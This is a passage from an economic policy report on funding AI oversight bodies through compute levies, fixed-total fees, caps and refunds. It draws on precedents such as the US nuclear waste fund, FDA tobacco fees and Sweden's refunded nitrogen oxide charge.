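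Governments have gone further with several smaller international charges, and with one for airlines that creates no fund. The table compares them with the EU's failed tax on financial transactions.

| Charge | Rate | Who pays and who spends | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-ticket levy, from 2006 | €1 to €40 a ticket in France at first | Passengers pay through national taxes; Unitaid, a global health agency, spends | Over €150 million a year from France in the early years |
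| Share of carbon credits under the Kyoto Protocol | 2% of the credits issued | Project developers give up credits; the Adaptation Fund sells them and spends the proceeds | About $200 million in total |
| EU plastics contribution, from 2021 | €0.80 per kilogram of unrecycled plastic packaging | Member states pay; the EU budget spends | About €7 billion in 2023 |
| EU financial transaction tax, proposed in 2011 | 0.1% on shares and bonds, 0.01% on derivatives | Financial firms would have paid; the EU and national budgets would have spent | None; the forecast was €57 billion a year |
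| CORSIA, for international flights, from 2021 | The price of enough carbon credits to offset emissions above a baseline | Airlines pay the sellers of credits | None for any central fund |

France and Brazil led the campaign for the air-ticket levy, which was meant to pay for treating HIV, tuberculosis and malaria in poor countries. It did not need to reduce flying to do this. A French passenger in economy class paid €1 on a flight within Europe and €4 on a longer one. If a long-haul ticket cost €500 and demand had an elasticity of 1, the €4 charge would have cut sales by about 0.8 per cent, too little to notice in a growing industry.

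Governments could also easily join or refuse the air-ticket levy. Each participating country passed its own law, set its own rate and collected the money through its own tax system. Only about ten countries ever took part, most of them in Africa, and France supplied much of Unitaid's money. Britain helped found Unitaid but paid from its aid budget. The levy shows that willing governments can finance an international body without a treaty that binds every country, although the body then depends heavily on one or two of those governments.

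The Kyoto Protocol's levy on carbon credits was compulsory, but it applied to an asset that governments had only just created. Under the protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, projects that cut emissions in developing countries earned credits, which their developers could sell to rich countries and their companies. The protocol sent 2 per cent of the credits from most projects to a fund that helps poor countries adapt to climate change. The credits were meant to reduce emissions, so the levy only had to raise money.

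Its weakness was that the fund received credits rather than a fixed sum. The price of a credit was above €20 for part of 2008 and below €1 by the end of 2012, after a recession in Europe, a glut of credits and new European limits on their use. For every million credits issued, the fund got 20,000, which were worth €400,000 at €20 each and €10,000 at 50 cents. The charge did not cause the fall, so even a low levy that changes nobody's behaviour can be an unreliable source of income if its base loses value. An inspectorate funded by a percentage of chip prices would also lose income if those prices collapsed.

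Governments separated the two aims when they wrote the rules for a successor market under the Paris Agreement. Five per cent of credits go to the Adaptation Fund to raise money, and at least another 2 per cent are cancelled so that nobody can use them to justify further emissions.

The EU adopted its plastics contribution with the stated aims of raising money for its budget and giving member states a reason to recycle. A country with a million tonnes of unrecycled plastic packaging owes €800 million, or somewhat less if it is one of the poorer members that get a reduction. Each 100,000 tonnes it recycles saves it €80 million.

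The EU's plastics contribution can reduce waste without leaving a hole in the EU budget. Member states also pay according to their national income, and these payments would rise to cover the lost revenue if Europe recycled all its plastic. This also made the contribution easier to accept, because it mainly changed how countries divided an existing bill. The drawback is that companies that make packaging pay only if their own government passes the charge on. Spain taxes plastic packaging at €0.45 a kilogram, but many other governments pay from their general budgets. It is therefore hard to attribute any particular rise in recycling to the contribution.

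The European Commission's financial transaction tax was much more ambitious. The Commission wanted banks to help pay for the financial crisis and wanted to discourage trading that did little for the economy. All the member states had to agree, and several refused, including Britain, which had Europe's largest financial centre, and Sweden, which had its own failed tax in mind. Eleven countries tried to continue without them in 2013. The Commission then forecast that the tax would raise €30 billion to €35 billion a year, after allowing for a 75 per cent fall in taxed derivatives trading.

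People who thought there was too much speculation wanted that fall in trading, but to finance ministers it meant lost revenue and perhaps lost jobs, since nobody could tell how much of the trading would stop and how much would move to London or New York. Estonia soon left the group. The others could not agree on which trades to tax or how to share the money. By 2019 they were discussing a much narrower tax that covered shares but not derivatives, and they never adopted that either.

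CORSIA, which the UN's aviation agency agreed in 2016, avoids any argument over revenue because airlines pay the projects that sell carbon credits, and no international body gets a fund to spend. Airlines on the routes it covers must buy credits for emissions above a baseline, which since 2024 has been 85 per cent of the 2019 level. Gabbatiss calculates that the shipping framework's price of $380 a tonne was about 100 times the average price of CORSIA credits in 2022 and 20 times the price in 2025, which implies credit prices of about $4 and $19 a tonne. Critics consider the scheme ineffective because it relies on cheap offsets. At these prices, airlines have little reason to fly less or change their fuel.

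### What states would accept

The shipping framework won its majority partly because it claimed two aims. It could attract countries that wanted cleaner ships, shipowners who wanted help with the price of clean fuel, and poorer countries that wanted money. Tristan Smith, a UCL professor who follows the talks, told The Maritime Executive that the agreement had been possible because it balanced the industry's needs with those of low-income countries.

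Raising money also gave opponents their best argument, because American officials could call the framework a global tax. That would have been harder to say of a fuel standard alone. Their conditions in November 2026 allow for a fuel target but rule out a fund. Even so, a standard without a charge might have failed in 2025. The United States was still asking for rules without mandates in March 2026, and oil producers had their own reasons to resist any strict limit on fuel. Having two aims probably won the framework some votes but lost it the consent of the United States, the country most able to punish its supporters.

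Among the other cases, the number of aims seems to matter less than who controls the money. Governments accepted charges that they collected themselves, that replaced part of an existing payment or that fell on a newly created asset. They also accepted CORSIA, which gives no international body any revenue, but they have resisted large new funds. This is only a rough guide, because there are few cases and several are confined to Europe. The UN's plan for a global fund on AI also fits the pattern, since it relies on voluntary contributions.

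An international AI levy would need to raise only about a fifteenth of what UCL expected the shipping fund to collect to pay for the four oversight bodies costed earlier, so few customers would notice it in the price of AI services. It might still fail if governments object on principle, as the United States did to a shipping fund outside its control, even though the cost to each American was small.

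Other countries would also find it much harder to impose a compute levy without American consent than a shipping levy. The Cato Institute notes that ships registered elsewhere carry more than 99 per cent of US foreign trade by sea, so the IMO's members could in theory charge most of the ships carrying that trade even if the United States objected. American companies own all five leading developers that Epoch AI studied, and much of their compute is in the United States. Other governments could tax data centres on their own territory or AI services sold there, but not training runs in the United States.

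An agreement in which each government charged its own companies and paid an agreed share of the inspectors' budget would come closer to what the United States says it can accept. It would resemble the air-ticket levy, including the danger that one large contributor could withdraw. A corrective levy could work similarly if governments agreed on a minimum rate and kept the revenue. But a rate of 100 per cent or more would almost certainly raise prices for customers, and the American conditions on shipping rule out charges that consumers end up paying, whoever gets the money.

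## Earmarking the money for oversight or paying it into general budgets

In the shipping talks, the United States objected above all to a fund that the IMO would control. A national compute levy raises a similar question about who controls the money within one government. Lawmakers can earmark the revenue, reserving it by law for a use such as AI oversight, or pay it into the general budget, where oversight competes for funding with schools, defence and everything else.

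An oversight fee is small enough to earmark in full. A levy high enough to slow developers would raise far more than inspectors could spend, so most of its revenue would have to go elsewhere.

### Arguments for earmarking and for pooling

The modern case for earmarking goes back to Buchanan's *The Economics of Earmarked Taxes* (1963). When a government pools its taxes, voters must buy public services as a bundle. Suppose 1 per cent of the budget goes to AI inspectors and 99 per cent to everything else. A voter who wants twice as many inspectors, and is content with the rest, can only support a larger or smaller budget split the same way. If the inspectors had their own tax, the voter could decide how much they were worth and see what the money bought.

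Economists in the early twentieth century mostly disliked earmarking because it limits how a government can spend its money. Buchanan later replied that they had relied on a model of politics without democracy. When voters can respond to what a government does, paying for a service with a dedicated tax looks more like an ordinary purchase.

A compute levy is only loosely comparable to a purchase, because developers would pay and the public would get most of the benefit, and some developers might prefer to fund weak inspectors.

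Earmarking may also protect an agency from yearly politics. Alabama relies on earmarking more than any other US state, according to ITEP, a tax research group. About 16 per cent of the money the state raises goes into its general fund, and most of the rest goes to fixed uses, especially education. Supporters say lawmakers would otherwise spend the money on something else. But the protection lasts only as long as the tax does, and Unitaid still depends on a few governments keeping their ticket levies.

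The argument for paying the levy into general budgets is that an earmarked tax may raise more or less than the service it funds requires. Suppose a levy brings an AI inspectorate $100 million a year. The first $60 million pays for important tests, but the last $40 million pays for work worth only $10 million to the public. If food inspectors could have spent that $40 million preventing $80 million of illness, the earmark loses the public $70 million in benefits. The inspectorate could also run short in a year when developers release several dangerous models.

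Earmarking can also make no difference. If Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $10 million from a levy and cancelled its usual $10 million, the center would be no better off. The levy would in effect pay for whatever Congress did with the $10 million it saved.

Politicians may like earmarking more than they should. *Earmarked Taxation* (1999) models a parliament that supervises two agencies, one that collects taxes and one that spends them. Earmarking is less likely to be the best choice in this model than in older ones with a single, fully informed planner. A parliament that wants votes is more inclined to choose earmarking than one that wants to maximise welfare, and the service then costs more than it should.

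### Nuclear waste fees that Congress hardly spent

The United States has earmarked a fee for nuclear waste since 1983. Power companies paid the Department of Energy a flat amount for every kilowatt-hour their reactors generated. The fee brought in about $750 million a year, according to Cawley (2015) of the Congressional Budget Office. In return, the department was to start collecting the companies' spent fuel by 31 January 1998, but it still has not done so.

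Most of the Nuclear Waste Fund's income remains unspent. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* puts that income at $62.9 billion from 1983 to September 2025. Power companies paid $21.8 billion of it, and most of the rest was interest. The government had spent $11.5 billion, leaving $51.4 billion. In fiscal year 2025 the fund earned $1.9 billion, nearly all of it interest, while the government spent $22 million on the waste programme.

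Part of the reason is how the federal budget treats the money. Congress reserved the fees for waste disposal, but the department could not spend them until Congress approved the spending in a separate law. Bearden (2015), in *Nuclear Waste Fund*, told a House subcommittee that fees reduced the federal deficit in the year they came in. But any spending from the fund counted towards the annual limit on discretionary spending, and earlier fees could not offset it.

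To spend $1 billion from the fund on a repository, Congress would have had to cut $1 billion from other programmes under the same limit, even though power companies had already paid for the repository. Congress therefore had much less reason to spend the fee than to collect it. The federal funds for harbour maintenance and for cleaning up toxic sites work in the same way.

Besides the budget rules, the project faced opposition from Nevada. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain, in that state, as the only site to study, and it approved the site in 2002. *How an Amended DOE Contract for Nuclear Waste Will Affect New Reactors* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) explains that the state's opposition has kept the project from getting any money since 2010. Even if the department could have spent the fees freely, it might not have been able to open the site.

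The fee itself ended because nobody could say what it was paying for. The law required the energy secretary to check each year whether the fee was too high or too low. After the government abandoned Yucca Mountain, the department estimated that the fund could end up anywhere from $2 trillion short to $4.9 trillion in surplus. Silberman (2013) wrote for a federal appeals court in *National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners v. United States Department of Energy* that this range was "absolutely useless". The court ordered the secretary to propose a fee of zero, and collection stopped on 16 May 2014.

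Buchanan's argument held up in one respect, because the power companies knew exactly what they had bought and sued when they did not get it. In 2024 the department expected to owe them between $37.6 billion and $44.5 billion more for its broken contracts, about twice what they had paid in fees. The damages come from general taxpayers, not from the waste fund. *Fed. Circ. Backs Nuke Plants' Win In DOE Breach Case* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an appeals court upheld another $145 million for the owners of three closed plants.

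The department has since weakened this protection for the owners of new reactors. As Bowen and Ponangi read the revised contract, the department would not have to take a typical new reactor's waste until about 70 years after the reactor starts. If it misses that date because Congress has failed to act, it may owe nothing.

Governments may also be tempted to spend a large unspent balance on something else. *Reprocessing Gamble Could Drain Nuclear Waste Fund, Raise Electricity Prices*, a commentary in the power industry magazine POWER, warns that the Trump administration may spend the fund on extracting reusable material from spent fuel. The money could still pay for its original purpose. In July 2026 the administration named five states as candidates for storing nuclear waste (Patteson 2026, *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage*).

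An AI inspectorate with an earmarked levy could end up in the same position if it needed Congress's permission to spend each year's receipts. For nuclear waste, Bowen and Ponangi mention the possible remedy of a new single-purpose organisation with immediate access to the fees. Lawmakers would, however, have less control over an agency that did not have to ask them for money.

### Tobacco fees with a fixed total

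The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pays for its regulation of tobacco with a fee whose total revenue is fixed by Congress. The rate adjusts to raise that amount, whereas most taxes have a fixed rate and their revenue depends on how much people buy.

The U.S. Code's *User fees* (2023) set the total at $235 million for fiscal year 2010, the first full year, and raised it on a schedule to $712 million in 2019, where it has stayed. The FDA first divides the total among six classes of product, such as cigarettes, cigars and snuff. It then divides each class's portion among manufacturers and importers, roughly in proportion to their market share.

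Each product class's share of the fee depends on how much federal tax it generates, so the FDA's yearly figures show how far the cigarette market has shrunk. The table uses the FDA's *FY 2016 Tobacco User Fee Yearly Allocation Formulation by Product Class*, its later figures for 2023 fees, and its *Tobacco User Fee Assessment Formulation by Product Class* for 2026. The tax figures are from two years before each fee.

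| Fiscal year | Total fee | Federal cigarette tax | Cigarette companies' fee as a share of that tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $599 million | $5.12 billion | 11.5% |
| 2023 | $712 million | $4.19 billion | 14.2% |
| 2026 | $712 million | $3.22 billion | 18.6% |

Cigarette tax revenue fell by 37 per cent over the ten years covered by the tax data, while the FDA's total fee income rose by 19 per cent because the companies paid more for each cigarette they sold. Congress would have had to raise a percentage levy repeatedly to achieve the same result.

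Tobacco fees also avoid the problem with the nuclear waste fund. The FDA may collect them only to the extent that Congress has approved spending them that year, so the money cannot pile up unspent. The budget counts the fees as an offset to the spending, so $712 million of inspections paid for by $712 million of fees takes nothing from other programmes. But the FDA still needs Congress's approval every year, and it cannot make up a shortfall in fees because the statute forbids it to use other money for tobacco regulation.

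The fixed total of $712 million is not adjusted for inflation, and at 3 per cent inflation it would lose about a fifth of its buying power in seven years. The six classes also leave out e-cigarettes, so e-cigarette makers pay nothing towards the FDA's work on their products. A Senate bill would adjust the total for inflation from fiscal year 2027 and charge every class of tobacco product from 2029, according to the unofficial summary in congress.wiki's *Resources to Prevent Youth Vaping Act*.

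Congress has generally taken more care with the fees for medical products. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* explains that Congress usually renews these fees every five years, setting a total for the first year and a formula to adjust for inflation and other changes. At renewal, lawmakers can add new kinds of payers, and companies can bargain over how the agency treats them, since the agency would lose the fees without renewal.

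### Europe's fee on large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms and search engines pay for their own supervision. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission supervises them and divides the cost among them mainly by number of users. Each company's fee is capped at 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income and also depends on whether it made a profit or a loss (InnovationAus, *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate*). Meta expected to owe €11 million for 2024 (Brussels Signal, *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees*, 2025).

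The cap keeps the fee affordable, but it makes a company's payment depend on its profits as well as on how much supervision it needs. A company with a net income of €10 billion can owe up to €5 million, while a company that made a loss has no net income to charge.

This would be a serious flaw in a fee on AI developers, which may lose money for years while they build their most powerful models. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). If OpenAI reported a loss, it would owe nothing, however much work ChatGPT created for the Commission. A share based on compute would avoid this problem, because training a large model takes a lot of compute.

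Meta and TikTok challenged their fees for 2023, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them. The Commission had adopted its method for counting users as part of its decisions on individual companies. The judges held that it should have adopted the method in a delegated act, a kind of regulation that the European Parliament or the member states can block.

The companies still had to pay. The judges found no error in the obligation itself, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union. They kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgments became final, so that the Commission could adopt its method properly and issue new decisions. The Commission called this "a purely formal correction", according to Insurance Journal (2025), and did not have to refund the money in the meantime. Tar and Newman (2025) point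 out in *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved* that the judges did not settle whether the Commission could fairly rely on other companies' data to count users.

Companies have continued to dispute how the Commission counts users. Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a case about whether the pornographic site Stripchat was large enough for the stricter rules, not how much it should pay. Its owner reported about 31 million monthly users, the Commission counted about 62 million, and the owner later revised its figure to 37 million. In October 2026 the General Court held that the Commission could reject the owner's adjustment for visitors who left after one page, as long as it gave sufficient reasons. The Commission had still not adopted a standard method for deciding which platforms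 are large enough for those rules.

AI developers could have similar disputes over how to count compute. One might count only the hours its chips were busy, while another might count every chip it had rented. A government could reduce these disputes by writing the counting method into the law before it bills any developer.

### A fixed total for AI oversight

An agency that charges developers a percentage of their compute spending loses income if AI development slows. Suppose it receives 0.1 per cent of the $100 billion that developers spend, or $100 million. If its inspectors stop several training runs and spending falls by 40 per cent, the agency loses $40 million and may have to dismiss some of those inspectors. Even honest managers could hesitate to stop a run when the decision is close. If the agency instead collected a fixed total of $100 million, its income would not depend on how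 much compute developers bought.

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict limits on AI, has suggested the FDA as a model. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes a federal regulator that would license large training runs and data centres and could be funded by fees from the companies it regulates. The proposal does not specify whether total fees would be fixed. The FDA as a whole expects to get $3.9 billion of its $7.2 billion budget for fiscal year 2027 from fees, according to *FDA budget proposal* (Eglovitch, 2026).

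The contest model used earlier can show how developers might respond. If the agency divides a fixed total *F* by each developer's share of compute, *x<sub>i</sub>*/*X*, a developer competing for a prize *V* has an expected profit of

*Vx<sub>i</sub>*/*X* − *Fx<sub>i</sub>*/*X* − *x<sub>i</sub>* = (*V* − *F*)*x<sub>i</sub>*/*X* − *x<sub>i</sub>*

The fee has the same effect as reducing the prize by *F*. A fee of $780 million would fund the four oversight bodies costed earlier. With three developers and a prize of $90 billion, it would cut total compute from $60 billion to $59.5 billion. An ordinary levy would need a rate of about 1.3 per cent to raise the same amount, and would cut compute to $59.2 billion. If one developer left the race, the fixed fee would still raise $780 million from the other two.

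Charging developers a fixed total, split according to their shares of compute, is a poor way to slow them. A developer that cuts its compute alone pays less, but if they all cut by the same proportion, their shares and bills stay the same. In this contest, halving total compute would require a fixed total of $45 billion, while an ordinary levy would do it at a rate of 100 per cent and collect only $30 billion.

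A fixed total is also riskier with five payers than with a whole industry. If four frontier developers moved abroad, the fifth would owe the entire amount and might leave as well. A cap like the EU's would protect the last payer, but the agency would lose the guaranteed income that the fixed total was meant to provide.

The total would also have to grow with the industry. Tying the fee directly to compute would bring back the incentive problem, but Congress could write a rising schedule into the law, as it did for tobacco. It could also set a new schedule every few years, based on the number of models the agency expected to test.

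### Where the rest of a corrective levy would go

A 10 per cent levy on the $730 billion that the four largest buyers plan to spend in 2026 would raise $73 billion if they still bought as much as planned, or about $66 billion if their demand had a price elasticity of 1. The four oversight bodies would need just over 1 per cent of the $66 billion. The FDA, which regulates medicines, most food and tobacco, has requested a total budget equal to about a ninth of it.

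If Congress earmarked all $66 billion for AI oversight, the agency would have to waste most of it or leave it unspent. In one year, the agency could build up a larger balance than the nuclear waste fund has after more than four decades.

The remaining $65 billion or so could go into the general budget, which is the simplest choice if lawmakers can spend it well. Andrew Yang, who ran for president in 2020 promising a basic income, wants AI tax revenue to go directly to ordinary people, according to PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026). Dividing the $65 billion equally would give each American about $190 a year. Faivre and Cen suggest directing tax revenue to the people who bear AI's costs, such as residents with higher electricity bills, creators whose work developers use for training, and displaced workers. They also mention broader uses such as education and infrastructure.

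The revenue from a corrective levy would be better spent on payments that rise and fall with it than on permanent programmes. If compute purchases fell by half, because of the levy or for any other reason, the yearly payment to each American would fall to about $95, but the government would not have to close schools or dismiss staff.

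## Designs that separate or combine the two purposes

Spending a levy's revenue wisely makes a high rate more tolerable, but the government is still using one rate both to raise money and to slow development. It could instead combine the levy with a limit on compute, return the revenue to developers, or charge two separate rates.

### When a limit is better than a price

A government that knew exactly how much developers valued compute could reduce purchases by the same amount with either a levy or a cap. If a 25 per cent levy would cut purchases to $80 billion, an $80 billion cap would too. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out which does better when the government has to guess.

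Let *C* be what it costs developers to give up compute and *B* the harm that this prevents. The government's estimate of the cost of giving up one more unit is wrong by an unknown amount with variance σ<sup>2</sup>. To a close approximation, the advantage of a price over a limit is

Δ = σ<sup>2</sup>(*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″<sup>2</sup>)

*C*″ is how fast the cost of each additional unit rises, and *B*″, which is negative, is how fast the benefit of each additional unit falls. A price is better than a limit when the marginal cost changes faster than the marginal benefit, and worse when it changes more slowly.

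Suppose each $1 billion of compute does $250 million of expected harm, however much developers buy. The government expects a 25 per cent levy to reduce purchases from $100 billion to $80 billion, but demand may be stronger or weaker than expected, leaving purchases at $90 billion or $70 billion with equal probability. Either amount is right by Pigou's rule, because the levy equals the expected harm. A cap of $80 billion would forbid some worthwhile compute if demand were strong and allow some that does more harm than good if demand were weak. If the demand curve is a straight line, the cap wastes about $0.6 billion in either case.

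Now suppose that compute purchases are harmless up to $85 billion and cause a disaster beyond that. With the 25 per cent levy, there is a one-in-two chance that purchases reach $90 billion and cause the disaster. A levy of just over 31 per cent would prevent it, but if demand were weak, purchases would fall to $65 billion, which is $20 billion below the safe limit. A cap of $85 billion would work in both cases. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency airlift, in which a government that offered a price per flight might get disastrously few planes.

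But the case for a levy is partly restored because nobody knows where such a line lies for AI. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the next $50 billion of spending contains a line, and that it is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. Each extra billion then adds a one-in-5,000 chance of disaster. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the expected harm is $200 million per billion spent, which a 20 per cent levy would match. A limit becomes more attractive if tests can reveal the line as developers approach it.

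In Weitzman's model, uncertainty about the harm favours neither a levy nor a limit unless the harm tends to be greater when using less compute would cost developers more. This is probably true of AI. If models turn out to be more powerful than expected, developers will value compute more, and each unit may also be more dangerous. Under a fixed levy, they would buy more compute just when it may do more harm, which strengthens the case for a limit.

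A price has an advantage when many producers have different costs, because those who can cut back most cheaply then cut back most. The advantage would be smaller with a handful of developers who use similar chips and methods. Tradable permits could give a limit the same flexibility, but the blogger felipecalerof doubts that they would suit AI. A tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever it comes from, while an operation in frontier research may be more dangerous than one at a startup. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* similarly finds that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. If a careless developer bought permits from a careful one, total compute would stay the same but the risk would rise.

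### A cap on research with a tax below it

In June 2026, felipecalerof proposed using both instruments on R&D compute. He is not sure that a slowdown will ever be desirable, but wants governments to have one ready in case they see strong evidence of catastrophic risk or AI begins to improve its own software faster than people can adapt. The plan has four parts:

- A hard cap limits the total compute each company can use for R&D in a year.
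- A tax applies below the cap, at a rate that rises with the amount of compute. It starts above a threshold, so small companies pay nothing.
- A separate cap limits the compute in any single training run.
- A company can use more R&D compute if regulators approve its safety case, a structured argument that it can manage the risks of faster progress.

He would deal with mass unemployment separately, through a tax on the use of AI that increased with the model's capability.

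felipecalerof targets R&D compute because developers use it to find better algorithms. A token tax would miss most of the danger from more capable models, and a ban on data centres would also stop harmless tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A cap on training runs alone would leave developers free to spend the rest of their compute on better methods. felipecalerof still adds a separate cap on runs, because otherwise a company could put its whole R&D allowance into one. If final runs normally take a tenth of R&D compute, that run could be almost ten times the usual size.

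The design follows Weitzman's reasoning by using caps for harms that could arrive suddenly, such as losing control of a model, and a tax for harms that grow slowly enough to give society time to adapt. Developers can pay the tax on their most valuable research and drop the rest.

As felipecalerof concedes, the tax slows developers less as they become willing to pay more. He does not suggest rates, so the ones in this example are invented. The first $5 billion of R&D compute is untaxed, the next $5 billion is taxed at 50 per cent and the $5 billion after that at 200 per cent, with a hard cap at $15 billion. If each dollar of compute is worth $2.50 to a developer, the developer buys $10 billion of compute and pays $2.5 billion in tax. Once better methods make each dollar of compute worth $3.50, the developer buys the full $15 billion and pays $12.5 billion in tax. The government's revenue rises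 fivefold, but only the cap still limits how much compute the developer buys.

The allowance for safety cases would give developers a commercial reason to invest in safety, since approval would bring them more compute. It would also combine the two purposes of a levy, because an oversight fee could pay the experts who judge the cases. However, felipecalerof prefers a general slowdown to detailed safety rules partly because people disagree about what "safe enough" means. Regulators would have to settle that question before approving any safety case.

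He wants the slowdown to come during what he calls a critical window, the period just before models become dangerous, when preparation is most useful. A six-month pause years earlier would only delay the window. Limiting compute to slow growth throughout the window would lengthen it. Extra time could also do harm if nobody used it well, since thieves would have longer to steal a powerful model.

### Measurement, splitting and stored-up progress

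R&D compute is harder to measure than one large training run, because developers spread it over many experiments. felipecalerof would count every operation, including those in failed runs, and would check the total by subtracting inference from all the compute a company owns. A dishonest company could still label research as inference. The cap on single runs would limit the harm from this, because a huge training run is harder to disguise. Even an honest company would find some cases unclear, such as compute that produces artificial training data. His rule is to count any compute or paid access to models that the company controls and that benefits its R&D.

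Companies could also avoid a cap by splitting up. Under the invented schedule, a company that uses $15 billion of compute pays $12.5 billion in tax, but three subsidiaries that each use $5 billion pay nothing. To prevent this, the tax authority would have to treat related companies as one. Even then, separate companies could share methods through published papers, so felipecalerof acknowledges that the whole field might need a cap too. Company caps would also hold back the leaders while their followers caught up, which could increase the pressure to cut corners.

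Any of these limits would create an overhang of unused progress in chips and algorithms, which would increase the reward for breaking the limit. felipecalerof prefers slow growth to a complete pause partly because growth would use some of that progress as it arrives. A slowdown of several years might also reduce the overhang, because chip-makers with fewer orders would learn less from production. He is not confident about this, since it depends on how strongly demand for chips would respond.

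### Sweden's refunded charge

Since 1992, Sweden has charged large combustion plants for emitting nitrogen oxides, which contribute to acid rain and breathing problems. A plant pays for each kilogram it emits, and the government returns nearly all the money to the plants in proportion to the useful energy each produces. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner (2010), in *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge*, explain that the refund made it politically possible to set a high charge, initially 40 kronor a kilogram. The refund also protected large plants that competed with smaller ones, which were exempt because monitoring them would have cost too much.

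The rate has been 50 kronor since 2008, according to the Swedish Environmental Protection Agency's annual report, *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025). In 2024, 288 facilities owed about 573 million kronor and got back about 561 million, or 8.61 kronor for each megawatt-hour of energy. The table applies these figures to three plants that each produce 100,000 megawatt-hours.

| Emissions per megawatt-hour | Charge (kronor) | Refund (kronor) | Net result (kronor) |
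|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 kg | 500,000 | 861,000 | Gains 361,000 |
| 0.176 kg (average) | 880,000 | 861,000 | Pays 19,000 |
| 0.30 kg | 1,500,000 | 861,000 | Pays 639,000 |

A plant can therefore save 50 kronor by cutting a kilogram of emissions, although the industry as a whole pays almost nothing. Emissions per unit of energy fell by 40 per cent in the first three years and had halved by 2007. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner report that about a third of the early cuts cost little or nothing, because operators only had to adjust how they burned their fuel.

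The charge was not the only cause, since Sweden had already begun to set emission limits for individual plants in 1988. But according to the Swedish EPA, industry's emissions from burning fuel have halved since 1990, while emissions from industrial processes, which the charge does not cover, have fallen by about 18 per cent. Process emissions may be harder to cut, so the comparison is only suggestive. France introduced a charge at about 1 per cent of the Swedish rate, without continuous monitoring, and spent the money on research and subsidies for cleaner equipment. Researchers found no measurable effect on emissions.

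The Swedish result has a serious limitation for anyone who wants to slow AI. Total emissions from the plants in the scheme stayed at about 15,000 tonnes a year between 1992 and 2007 because their energy output grew by 77 per cent. Part of that growth came from smaller plants joining the scheme, but a refund based on output still gives plants little reason to produce less, even though it rewards cleaner production.

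Sweden's rules on measurement could transfer to AI more easily. Under the law, as translated by the Swedish EPA, a plant may use its own readings only if it measures continuously with approved equipment. Otherwise it must use a formula, which usually gives a higher figure for its emissions. An accredited laboratory must check the equipment at least once a year, according to the Swedish EPA's *Environmental charge for emissions of nitrogen oxides*. An AI tax authority could similarly assume that every chip a developer controls spends the whole year on taxed research, unless the developer's records prove otherwise.

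### What an AI refund could depend on

If a plant produces a share *s* of all the energy in the scheme, it gets back that share of whatever it pays in. Cutting a kilogram of emissions therefore saves it not the whole charge *t* but

*t*(1 − *s*)

No Swedish owner has ever produced more than 12 per cent of the energy, so every owner has kept at least 88 per cent of the incentive. If five AI developers had equal shares of the market, each would keep 80 per cent, while a developer with half the market would keep only 50 per cent.

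A compute levy could return the money in proportion to tokens sold or revenue, which would be the closest match to the Swedish refund. This would give developers good reason to use compute efficiently, but also to sell more AI. A refund for safety spending would be harder to administer, although it sounds better. Developers would have a strong incentive to call their work safety research, and officials would find it much harder to tell safety research from ordinary research than to recognise a filter on a chimney.

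Refunds for good results in safety tests would avoid paying developers just for spending money, but could discourage them from sharing what they learned. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner show that a plant which shares a cleaner method helps its rivals reduce their emissions, which shrinks the fund that pays its own refund. Likewise, if refunds depended on developers' relative safety scores, a developer that shared a good safety technique would lose money.

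Equal refunds would avoid these problems. In the earlier contest between three developers for a $90 billion prize, the government could charge a 150 per cent levy and give each developer a third of the revenue. A developer that buys another dollar of compute then pays $1.50 in levy and gets 50 cents back, a net levy of 100 per cent. Each developer buys $10 billion of compute, half as much as without the levy, and gets back the full $15 billion it pays in levy. Its expected profit rises from $10 billion to $20 billion, because all three spend less on cancelling out each other's efforts.

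In this contest, developers therefore have reason to welcome a high levy. The government could also keep $780 million for the four oversight bodies before returning the rest. That would be 1.7 per cent of the revenue, close to the 1.9 per cent that the Swedish agency kept for administration in 2024. But equal refunds would tempt companies to split up and claim more shares. The government could prevent this by publishing a fixed list of recipients, but new competitors would then pay the levy and get no refund.

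### A small fee and a steep surcharge

A simpler way to separate the two purposes is to charge two rates. Every buyer of compute pays a small fee for oversight, and a developer also pays a surcharge on R&D compute above a threshold. The oversight bodies receive the fee but none of the surcharge. The surcharge revenue goes either to the public, in payments that vary with the amount raised, or back to developers.

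Suppose buyers plan to spend $730 billion on compute and the fee is 0.12 per cent. Five developers each plan to spend $20 billion of this on R&D, and the surcharge is 100 per cent on anything above $10 billion. The table assumes that each dollar of R&D compute they give up also reduces the fee's base by a dollar. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Elasticity | R&D compute, each developer | Fee revenue | Surcharge revenue |
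|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.88 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | 14.1 | 0.84 | 20.7 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 0.82 | 0 |

The surcharge could raise $50 billion or nothing, but the fee always covers the $780 million that the four bodies need. With an elasticity of 1, the surcharge discourages so much of the compute it taxes that it raises no money, and an agency that relied on it would lose all its income. A fixed-total fee, like the one US tobacco companies pay, would protect the oversight bodies even from the small losses in the table. As for slowing development, the delay formula implies that halving R&D compute would cause a delay of about five months if that compute grows fivefold a year.

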